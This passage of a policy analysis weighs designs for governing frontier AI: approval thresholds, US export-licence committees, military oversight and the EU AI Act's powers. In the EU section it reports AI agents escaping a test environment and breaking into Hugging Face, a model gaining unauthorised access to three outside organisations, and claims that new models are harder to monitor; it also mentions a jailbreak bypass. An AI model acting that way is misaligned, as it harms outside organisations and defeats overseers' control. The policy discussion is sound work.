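Some simple arithmetic shows how an agency's priorities affect what it approves. Let p be the chance that a product causes serious harm, B the benefit if the agency approves it and H the loss if the harm occurs. The agency gives these amounts weights wB and wH. It expects a weighted benefit of wB × B and a weighted loss of p × wH × H, so it approves the product if

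p < (wB × B) / (wH × H)

Suppose that B is 100 and H is 10,000, in any common unit. These figures are only for illustration.

| Agency | Weight on benefit | Weight on harm | Approves if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Promoter | 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Cautious regulator | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1% |

A product with a benefit of 100 and a 1.5% chance of harm has an expected loss of 150. The promoter approves it, so the public loses 50 on average. The cautious regulator refuses a product with the same benefit but a 0.5% chance of harm. Its expected loss is only 50, so the public misses out on an average net gain of 50.

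Wrongly approving a product and wrongly refusing one are equally harmful, but they carry different risks for officials. Even at a 1.5% risk, most wrongly approved products will cause no disaster, but one that does will leave victims and lead to an inquiry. A wrong refusal never causes an accident, and the people who would have benefited may not know what they missed. An agency with no duty to promote anything therefore has good reason to give benefits little weight.

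Under the formula, an agency can also act like a promoter without undervaluing harm. If officials believe that p is half its true value, they will approve products with a true risk of up to 2%, just as if they had halved wH. This seems closer to what happened at the AEC, whose commissioners expected research to settle their doubts and then diverted money from the research. Better tests, especially ones run by people with nothing to gain from a new reactor, might have corrected that mistake, but a new mission statement would not have.

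### What a separate regulator gains and loses

Separating regulation from promotion helps most with finding out p. A regulator with its own budget can pay for tests that a promoter would rather postpone, and its leaders have no projects to promote. It can also publish bad news without damaging a programme of its own. The Senate committee gave the NRC a research office to try to secure these advantages.

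The benefits of splitting an agency take time to appear. The NRC drew nearly all its staff from the AEC's regulatory division, and they brought their habits with them. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that the NRC, as it then stood, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

Reactor developers later made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was slow and gave too little thought to the benefits of nuclear power. According to an article in Public Utilities Fortnightly, a few people had foreseen a "negative dynamic" when Congress created a free-standing regulator. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In terms of the formula, Congress was telling the NRC to raise wB. It's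 hard to tell how much the NRC's caution had held back nuclear power, because high construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also put utilities off new reactors.

Commerce's order against Fable 5 carried a similar risk of excessive caution, even though Commerce does more than regulate. Its export-control staff had a duty to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, but no comparable duty to count what hospitals or software firms would lose during the shutdown. A separate AI regulator with power only to refuse would tend to overlook the same kind of losses. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to estimate the losses from each refusal and decide within a fixed time, while leaving promotion and its funding to another agency.

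## How would a single body with civilian and military powers work?

Congress could instead give one body both civilian and military powers over AI. That body might license a model's public release, choose which hospitals get it early, control its export and decide what the armed forces may do with it. It could be a single agency that holds all these powers, a board on which departments vote, or a coordinator who can only advise. The three forms differ most when departments disagree. An agency head settles the dispute alone, a board votes, and a coordinator has to persuade the departments or take the matter to the president.

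### An agency, a board or a coordinator

The Atomic Energy Commission came closest to combining civilian and military powers in one body. It made bombs and both funded and licensed reactors, so it rarely needed another department's agreement to act. A similar AI agency would have one team of testers and one threshold for restricting a model. But its head would also settle conflicts, such as one between a general who wants a model at once and an engineer who wants another month of tests, and outsiders might never learn of the disagreement.

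A coordinator is much easier to create, because no department has to give anything up. Under a law of January 2021, the US national cyber director reviews departments' cyber budgets and tells their heads whether the plans fit national strategy, but the heads keep their own powers. The Super Intelligence Force has no binding powers either. Coordinators can get results when the president visibly backs them, but a company cannot appeal against advice.

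Departments on a board keep their own staff and laws but decide certain questions together. The United States has had such a board for exports since December 1995, when President Clinton set up its present committees. It is a useful model for a joint AI body because it handles dual-use goods and gives the Pentagon a say in civilian trade.

### How the export-licence committees decide

An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control bureau at the Department of Commerce. BIS can decide some cases itself, but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* allows 90 days, the sum of the limits for each stage, for a case to be settled or referred to the president.

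| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Advice | Defense, Energy and State each recommend | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce civil servant | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
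| President | The president | 5 to appeal | 90 |

A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the law it relies on. If it sends no reasoned advice within 30 days, the bureau treats it as having no objection. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign later ones. The president has no deadline.

Few cases get that far. In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021, says that about 1% of applications traditionally reached it and that 5% to 10% of its decisions were appealed. At those rates, the 30,500 applications that the bureau processed in 2025 would have produced about 300 disputes and 15 to 30 appeals. Most disputes therefore end without a vote, because the chair hears the departments and rules. Appeals go one level up to the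 political appointees, who do vote. If they tie, the chair's ruling stands.

Kim thinks this keeps any one department from dominating. She was arguing against a proposal in Congress to give individual departments more power, and she rejects the claim that Commerce routinely ignores the Pentagon. In her account, most of the chair's decisions followed unanimous advice.

Intelligence officials may attend but have no vote, and staff of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, have no vote either. Under the same rules, the government's testers could inform a decision about a model but not block it.

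Congress made an exception for emerging technology in section 4822 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, under which the Operating Committee may decide such cases by majority vote at the first hearing. If Anthropic had applied for a licence for Fable 5, which Lutnick had treated partly as emerging technology, the other departments might have outvoted Commerce.

Another committee of the same departments decides on companies rather than shipments. According to the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, it votes within 30 days on proposals to add a firm to the Entity List, a list of firms that need a licence to receive American goods. It has the same time limit for deciding whether to approve "validated end-users", vetted foreign firms that can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Validated end-user status is close to trusted access for AI. Approval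 takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it, while removal takes only a majority.

### How well the committees work now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page still describes the committee as the first step in a dispute. But in July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked Commerce whether the dispute committees were still meeting regularly. She wrote that licences took 62 days on average in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and cited reports that the head of the bureau was stalling applications by reviewing large numbers of documents himself.

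An average of 62 days is within the legal limit, but some exporters wait far longer. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days and only 22% reported averages within 90. The survey had 31 usable responses, mostly from the chip industry, and CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences were more likely to reply. Early in 2025, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its *Annual Report to Congress* that it is doing its job "more effectively than ever", and cites about $324 million in penalties for 2025.

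Joint decision-making is probably not the main cause of the delays. In an industry survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), 30% of companies thought the bureau largely or moderately kept to its procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other export-control agencies. The interdepartmental committee that reviews foreign investment kept close to its usual times in 2025, although funding lapses paused its deadlines for more than 120 days, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A joint board can therefore be prompt, but the department that chairs it can stall it, because an exporter gets no automatic approval when Commerce misses the deadline.

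The chair also controls information and can weaken the other members' votes by changing the result afterwards. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that reviewers in other departments lacked easy access to the bureau's reports on foreign buyers. Some had recommended refusing a licence only because the dispute procedure would let them see more of the file. Defense officials said the bureau had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed them. The bureau acknowledged doing this in five cases, saying the conditions were redundant or did not apply, and accepted GAO's recommendation to consult first.

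### China's party-led version

China combines civilian and military powers at the top of the Communist Party but keeps them separate at lower levels. In January 2017 the Politburo created the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, headed by Xi Jinping, to carry out the policy known as military-civil fusion. The commission works to remove barriers between civilian and defence research, industry and purchasing. It directs ministries and the armed forces but does not license products.

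A different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, registers AI models. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the agency before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public are exempt. In the 2024 version of the technical standard for these assessments, most of the checks concern a model's output, including banned political content and discrimination, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how well it can break into networks.

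In China, the party leadership controls both the civilian and military sides. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission and the party commission whose office is the Cyberspace Administration. He can settle a conflict between registration and military demand without a vote or a published reason. Companies cannot take a party commission to court, though they may be able to contest a regulator's penalty.

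It is hard to tell how much the fusion commission still decides. State media reported several of its meetings in 2017 and 2018 but very little since, and party documents now tend to use the term "integrated national strategic system" instead of "fusion". The commission may have become less important or just more secretive.

### One decision from notice to review

Congress could create a board for frontier models from the four departments that review export licences, plus Homeland Security, whose cyber agency works with hospitals and utilities. With five members, the board could not tie if all of them voted. The table shows how it might handle a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The time limits up to the vote come from the export rules, and the later ones are illustrative.

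| Step | Who acts | Evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developer | Its own test results, safeguards and proposed users | Day 0, before any outside access |
| Classification | Government testing institute | Quick tests against a published threshold | Day 9 |
| Testing | Testing institute, with help from the NSA | Cyber ranges, attacks on the safeguards, intelligence on likely misuse | Day 39 |
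| Vote | Five departments | Test report and written recommendations | Day 53 |
| Graded access | Developer, under the board's conditions | List of permitted users and uses | Begins on approval, expires after six months |
| Monitoring | Developer, with checks by the institute | Logs, incident reports, new jailbreaks | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Suspension | Chair | Written finding of urgent danger | Immediate, but lapses after 14 days without a vote |
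| Appeal | Independent panel with security clearances | Full record, including secret evidence | 14 days |
| Review | Board, then Congress | Harms, benefits and the cost of refusals | Before each expiry, and yearly |

If a model were below the threshold on day 9, the review would end and its developer could release it. If it were above the threshold, the board would get a report on what the model can do and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. Thirty days should be enough for testing, given that the UK's AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. The 53-day wait would still be long, at more than a third of AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks.

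Each department would then recommend a level of access. Homeland Security might want the model in hospitals and power companies at once, State might want allied governments included, and Defense might want to keep it from any firm that also sells to rivals. The board would vote on a list of users and conditions, give its reasons and set an expiry date.

If someone found a way around the safeguards in the tenth week, the chair could suspend access alone, because five departments may be too slow to act in an emergency. American judges can issue emergency orders without hearing the other side, and these normally lapse after 14 days. Under the same limit, the Fable 5 order would have ended on 26 June unless a majority had voted to continue it. The chair would also have to explain why a narrower step, such as cutting off only the general public, would not work.

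Appeals should be open to users as well as developers. A security researcher whom the board removes from the list loses a tool she uses for work, and the developer may have no reason to appeal for her. The appeals panel would need members who had not taken part in the vote and who had the security clearance to read the secret evidence on her behalf.

### Who decides on military use?

Defense has a say in civilian exports through the export committees, but Commerce does not vote on what the Pentagon does with its own software. The committees therefore don't show how a single body with both civilian and military powers would work.

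An AI board could apply one set of rules to everybody. The Pentagon would then ask the board to approve each class of use, such as defending its networks, analysing intelligence or selecting targets. Commanders would find it harder to ignore a fault that had already kept a model out of hospitals. But a board cannot sensibly vote on an operation in progress, and trade officials know little about the law of war.

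The alternative is to let the military oversee its own use of AI. Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, senior defence officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. These officials understand military operations, but nobody outside the department takes part in the approval. International texts don't settle who should check military AI. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) describes a political declaration, endorsed by more than 50 states, that calls for rigorous testing and safeguards throughout a system's life. It finds that details of how states would put such principles into practice are consistently missing.

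In a workable arrangement, the board and defence officials would share evidence but make separate decisions. The board would use the same tests for civilian and military versions of a model, and would decide how securely the Pentagon must store it and whether contractors or allies may have it. Defence officials would decide on particular operations under their own rules, and would report the types of use to the board and to Congress, in secret where necessary. This still relies on the Pentagon to describe its uses honestly, so the testing institute would need the right to inspect military versions too.

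### The value of setting conditions

An example with invented figures shows why a board needs more than the power to approve or refuse. Suppose that general release of a model has a benefit of 100 and a 3% chance of causing a loss of 5,000. Vetted access has a benefit of only 60, since fewer people can use the model, but the chance of the same loss falls to 0.2%.

- General release: 100 − (0.03 × 5,000) = −50
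- Vetted access: 60 − (0.002 × 5,000) = +50
- Refusal: 0

If a board can only say yes or no, it should refuse, and the public gets nothing, but if it can set conditions, it should choose vetted access, for a gain of 50.

Conditions also limit the damage from bias. The next table shows how much the options are worth according to the promoter that gives harm half its proper weight and the cautious regulator that gives benefits a tenth of theirs.

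| Body | General release | Vetted access | Refusal | Choice if it can set conditions | Choice if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | −50 | 50 | 0 | Vetted access | Refusal |
| Promoter | 25 | 55 | 0 | Vetted access | General release |
| Cautious regulator | −140 | −4 | 0 | Refusal | Refusal |

When the promoter can set conditions, its choice gives the public a gain of 50 instead of a loss of 50. The very cautious regulator refuses with or without that power.

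Conditions also help divided boards. Suppose two departments favour general release, two favour refusal and one favours vetted access. If the first two prefer vetted access to refusal, vetted access beats refusal by three votes to two, even though only one department ranked it first. In a yes-or-no vote, that department would have to choose between two outcomes it dislikes.

Vetted access is better than refusal only while the chance of the loss stays below 60 ÷ 5,000, or 1.2%. If careless checks or stolen accounts made the risk six times as high, it would no longer be better. A developer who publishes a model's weights removes the option of vetted access.

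The right condition can also change quickly. If defenders used their early access to patch enough software to cut the risk from general release from 3% to 0.8%, general release would be worth 60 and become the better choice. A board with no duty to review its decision might keep the old restriction for years.

### Should the powers be joined at all?

The best reason to combine civilian and military powers is to make better use of intelligence. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is exploiting a new jailbreak, while civilian testers know whether the jailbreak is serious. A joint body could show the same people both kinds of evidence, which apparently did not happen with the suspected Chinese use of the Fable 5 bypass. GAO's findings suggest the body would also need a shared computer system and a duty to disclose, since departments can sit on the same committee and still withhold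 files from one another.

Developers would benefit from a single threshold. If the Pentagon and Commerce had shared a board, they would have had to settle their conflicting demands on Anthropic before giving it orders. They might not have acted faster, though. A single agency with a decisive head would probably decide fastest, and a board saves time only if its decision replaces the departments' separate decisions.

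Secrecy would be a serious drawback of a single body. Kim notes that the export committees tell companies the outcome but not the details of the debate, which leaves them guessing how similar cases would be decided. More military work would mean more classified evidence, and officials might start to classify embarrassing civilian findings too.

Military work could also crowd out civilian work. If a general and a rural hospital both need the same small team of testers, the general's request will usually sound more urgent. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) describes a related problem. Governments want private experts to be free to innovate and also want to control them, but cannot maximise both. The paper traces American policy on autonomous weapons through four approaches, from working with companies to imposing strict rules on them, and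 finds that officials kept changing course because each approach left them dissatisfied. The study covers only one country and one field, but if the pattern holds, any joint body will need regular revision.

Favouritism can arise wherever officials have discretion and information is poor. Several firms told CSIS that they had hired lawyers with personal connections to bureau officials just to learn the status of their applications. In the letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren makes the more serious charge that the bureau gave G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, licence-free access to advanced chips after Emirati officials and entities had invested in Trump family cryptocurrency ventures. She offers no proof that the investments led to the access, but without written reasons for the decision, the government can't easily show that they didn't.

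The strongest argument against a single agency is that it concentrates power. An agency that both licenses models and buys them for the army could hold up a civilian licence until the developer dropped its limits on military use. Under the divided American system, Anthropic could at least deal with two courts and several departments. A board makes such pressure harder because several departments would have to agree to it, but it offers less protection when they all answer to a president who wants to apply that pressure.

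### A remedy for each danger

Criteria written into law are the best protection against favouritism. Congress could list the grounds for choosing early users, such as how many people depend on a network and whether the applicant can fix the flaws it finds. A rejected hospital could then compare itself with those that were accepted. Criteria for restoring access, which Anthropic lacked in June, are just as important.

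Independent evaluation helps when military or commercial priorities would otherwise distort the evidence. The testing institute should have its own budget, a share of its staff reserved for civilian work, and the right to publish its results with working attack methods removed. It does not need a vote as long as the voting members cannot edit its report.

Written reasons limit secrecy, and the export rules already require them in a useful form. When the bureau intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant within five days, explain the legal basis, identify changes that might lead it to reconsider and name an official to talk to. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. But the bureau may leave out specific considerations for reasons of national security, and in an AI case that could cover nearly everything. The appeal panel should therefore see the full reasons and decide how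 much of them the company can see.

Expiry dates stop a temporary decision from becoming permanent. Export licences normally last four years. If AISI's doubling time held for that long, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete would double about ten times before the licence ran out. Six months seems more sensible for a frontier model. A suspension should expire much sooner than a permission, because whoever imposed it may have heard only one side. The Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke any licence without notice, and an AI board with that power should have to confirm each revocation by a vote.

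Judicial review is the main protection against a board that exceeds its powers. Congress would have to provide for it expressly, because current law exempts export controls from most such review. Judges can read secret evidence in private, but they tend to defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in the supply-chain case. They are better at checking whether a board followed its criteria than at judging whether a jailbreak was dangerous.

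Legislative oversight can expose slow or lopsided decisions that no single applicant would challenge. A law of August 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress on certain licence applications for listed firms in arms-embargoed countries, including the applicants' names and the outcomes, as Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) explains. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add the number of applications pending for 90 days or more and the reasons for the delay. Such reports come late, and departments sometimes fail to deliver them. In July 2026, Warren was still asking for the bureau's 2024 annual report. Congress can overrule a decision only by passing a law, under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling.

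An institutional veto goes furthest. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose that bodies such as universities and research funders have a protected power to stop transfers of AI research to military use. Set triggers would limit the veto, members would decide together, and those affected could appeal. In their model, n bodies share responsibility and each further body cooperates with probability α, so the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

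αⁿ⁻¹ / n

With six bodies and α at 0.95, the share is about 13%. A binding veto raises it to 100%, but only because the model assumes that a veto always works. The model is useful for showing how responsibility gets lost in a long chain, but it is not evidence that vetoes succeed. Sahoo and colleagues warn that hostile actors could capture the veto. A narrower veto would let the testing institute block general release, but not vetted access, until it had finished its tests.

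### Proposals for a power to block releases

Amodei asked Congress for a blocking power on 10 June, two days before the Fable 5 order. He thought early government action was at least a year behind the technology. He proposed mandatory tests by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He compared this to aircraft inspection. He also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein quotes him. Those safeguards are the hard part of the proposal, because an official could interpret "unacceptable" in a way that favours one company over another.

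OpenAI had published a weaker version on 2 June. Its blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release, but CAISI could not stop a launch. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. This is a serious weakness because CAISI's budget is small.

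Khan, a researcher at the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, has other objections. OpenAI does not define "severe risk", and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improving AI. Regulators have struggled to define such terms before. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, they had still not settled which incidents companies had to report. The blueprint would also replace state AI laws with a federal one. If Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had its methods ready, developers might face neither state rules nor working federal ones. The cost of audits and evaluations could also keep new companies out, depending on where Congress set the threshold and who paid.

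Several of these objections also apply to Amodei's plan. Regulators need better measurements to block a model than to evaluate one, because a mistaken refusal does more harm than a mistaken report. Khan also doubts that a new industry of private assessors is needed when only about five companies build frontier models, and thinks government testers might be faster and more independent.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, was still before Congress in 2026. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would require developers to join the programme and supply information, but not to pass the tests. The Energy Department has expert laboratories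 and long experience of handling secrets, but the bill would put civilian AI testing alongside the department's nuclear weapons programme.

All three plans focus on release, which may be too late because a company can misuse a model internally, or thieves can steal it, before anyone applies to launch it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggests in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that officials assess the most capable models inside each company about every three months. These assessments would cover unreleased models, but officials would need a right to enter the companies and more testers than CAISI probably has.

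Whatever power Congress chose, it would have to decide what happens when the testers run out of time. OpenAI would allow release, which in the earlier example means a loss of 50 for the public. If the model were refused instead, a slow or hostile agency could block it by doing nothing, as exporters say has happened to their licences. Congress could also make a late decision lead automatically to vetted access under standard conditions. In the example this is worth 50, and it gives both the developer and the government a reason to finish the tests.

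## What can the European Union decide when defence belongs to its member states?

The European Union can order a company to take an AI model off the civilian market, but it cannot tell any of its 27 governments how to use that model in war. Member states gave the EU wide powers over trade and the single market and kept most decisions on defence for themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the law on general-purpose AI models. National authorities grant export licences and run the armed forces. Ministers from the 27 governments meet in the Council to pass EU laws jointly with the European Parliament and to try to agree on foreign policy.

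### What the treaties leave to the states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments can still adopt a joint foreign or security policy in the Council, but Article 31 normally requires them to be unanimous. A government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by abstaining and making a formal declaration. It then does not have to apply the decision, though it must not obstruct the others. The decision fails if at least a third of the states, with at least a third of the EU's population, do this.

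The Council can sometimes act by qualified majority, for example to carry out a policy it has already adopted. This normally requires 55% of the states with 65% of the population. Any government can stop such a vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". National leaders can also agree unanimously to allow majority votes on other subjects. None of these exceptions covers decisions with military or defence implications, so a majority of governments could not use them to decide which AI models armies may use to choose targets.

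The unanimity rule does not apply to most EU law on AI, because this is market or trade law, which the Council can pass by majority. In Werner and Leifer, two 1995 cases about German exporters, the EU's Court of Justice held that controls on dual-use exports belong to trade policy even when their purpose is security. The EU can therefore pass a binding law on the export of a hacking tool over the objections of a few governments, but it could use the same tool on a joint military mission only if every government agreed or abstained.

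The limits of "national security" are also open to dispute. In October 2020 the Court ruled that governments could not escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security when they ordered telecom companies to keep or hand over customers' data. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal essay, argues that the AI Act's exclusion of national security conflicts with the Court's earlier rulings, and that a future judgment might narrow it. The essay also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers. For example, an intelligence service that scans a power grid for software flaws could be protecting either.

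### One product for a hospital and an army

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. An AI system here means a finished product, which may contain a general-purpose model.

Suppose a Spanish company sells hospitals a tool that finds flaws in their software, and an army later adapts it. *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, covers most of the situations that could follow.

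| Event | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the tool to hospitals | Yes |
| An army modifies the tool and uses it only to defend its own networks | Not to the army's use, but the company's sales to hospitals remain covered |
| The company markets one version to both hospitals and armies | Yes, and the company must comply, but armies may still use the tool for defence |
| The company builds a separate version only for an army | No |
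| The army lends its version to a hospital or the police | Yes, and the new user must make sure that the tool complies |

Whether the AI Act applies to a system depends on its purpose, even if the code has not changed. This leaves each army free to make its own decisions, but a hospital that borrows a military tool for civilian use has to make sure it complies with the Act, which is difficult because the army may have kept its test results secret.

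The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. A developer that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market has to meet the Act's rules for models even when some of its customers are armies. The rules are less clear for a model that a company builds for one defence ministry and sells to nobody else. Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security in general terms, so the Commission would probably have a weak case for regulating such a model.

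A civilian decision can still affect an army. If the Commission made a developer withdraw a model, an army that relied on the developer's public service might lose access along with civilian users such as hospitals, as the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June. An army with its own copy of the weights could keep using the model. European defence ministries that want to avoid losing access need their own copies or separate contracts.

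### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models must deal with risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can therefore act if a civilian model would help somebody build a weapon, but it has no such power over an army that uses a model in its weapons.

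The Commission can take increasingly severe steps. It can demand documents and other information from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

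The Commission's powers over AI models are mostly powers to restrict. Developers don't need its permission to launch a model, and it can't make them give hospitals early access. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, but the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported two days later that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Some questions were about copyright and training data. The Commission also asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation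 and how they monitor use.

Two incidents that summer had made security more urgent. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (*KI-Angriffe*, Rhein-Zeitung, 2026).

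*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament were still urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission says it is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's German news report *EU-Kommission* (2026).

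### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

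The Act's wording gives the official limited support. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and an attack on another company takes place in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape well. The lawyers' reading, however, would exempt a developer while its model is harming outsiders. The Commission could avoid the dispute in some cases by showing that the developer was already selling the same model, or a close version of it, in the EU.

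Even if the Commission wins this argument, it can intervene only once a model has escaped. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but if the testing exemption applies, a developer could refuse evaluation until launch. The Commission would then need the developer's cooperation to test a model earlier, as American officials do under Executive Order 14409. After launch it has an advantage over them, because it can fine a developer or remove a model under a law written for the purpose.

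### A common export list with national licences

Exports come under a different law, Regulation 2021/821. Its Annex I is a common list of goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the EU. The Commission updates the list, mostly to match what the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups of states have agreed. A company applies to the authorities of the member state where it is established, and only they decide whether to grant a licence.

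Before granting a licence, national authorities must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical export in the past three years. If so, they must consult that state. It has no veto, so they can still approve the export, but they must then explain their decision to the Commission and the other governments. This makes it harder for a company refused a licence in one country to get one quietly in another.

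The Regulation also has catch-all controls for items that are not on the list. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence because an item may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it. Another catch-all covers surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression or serious violations of human rights. The authority's notice works much like an American "is informed" letter, except that the authority must link the export to one of these uses. A ban on all foreigners, such as the one Commerce imposed on Fable 5, would be hard to justify on these grounds.

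It is unclear whether the military catch-all applies to China. The Regulation refers to embargoes that the Council or certain international bodies have formally imposed, but the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration by European leaders in 1989. National authorities can therefore reach different conclusions about whether an unlisted item for the Chinese army needs a licence.

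Articles 9 and 10 let a state control exports that the common list does not cover. Under Article 9 a government can control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Commission publishes these national lists. If France lists quantum computers, a Portuguese company does not automatically need a licence to export one. But under Article 10 the Portuguese authorities can rely on the French list, tell the company that its shipment is a security concern and require a licence.

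### How national decisions have differed

The examples below concern surveillance software, chip-making equipment and quantum computers. Two of the companies made software for breaking into phones and computers, the closest older product to an AI model that can exploit software flaws.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Italy | Withdrew the broad export licence of Hacking Team, a maker of intrusion software |
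| November 2021 | Greece | Licensed the company Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Began to require licences for advanced chip-making machines not on the common list |
| March 2024 | France | Began to require licences for quantum computers and related technology |
| July 2024 | Germany | Put quantum computers and some chip technology on its national list |
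| November 2025 | EU | Added quantum computers and more chip-making equipment to the common list |

Greek officials admitted to the Madagascar licence in December 2022, during a domestic scandal over the same spyware. The Italian and Greek decisions show how much depends on one national office. They were more than five years apart and rested on different evidence, so they don't prove that the two countries would have disagreed about the same application. No EU body had to approve the export of Predator, although a spyware attack launched from Madagascar could reach a phone in any member state.

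The quantum decisions allow a fairer comparison. A French company needed a licence from March 2024, while a company in a member state without its own list had no general duty to get one until November 2025, about 20 months later. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would double more than four times in 20 months. The same delay for a cyber-capable model could last longer than the model's lead over its rivals.

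National lists also had an advantage here. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The Dutch government could control these machines two years before the EU revised its list, and it hardly mattered whether Portugal or Latvia had the same rule. National controls work well when one country hosts the only supplier, but badly when a buyer can get a similar product from a neighbouring country.

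### Models, weights and cloud access

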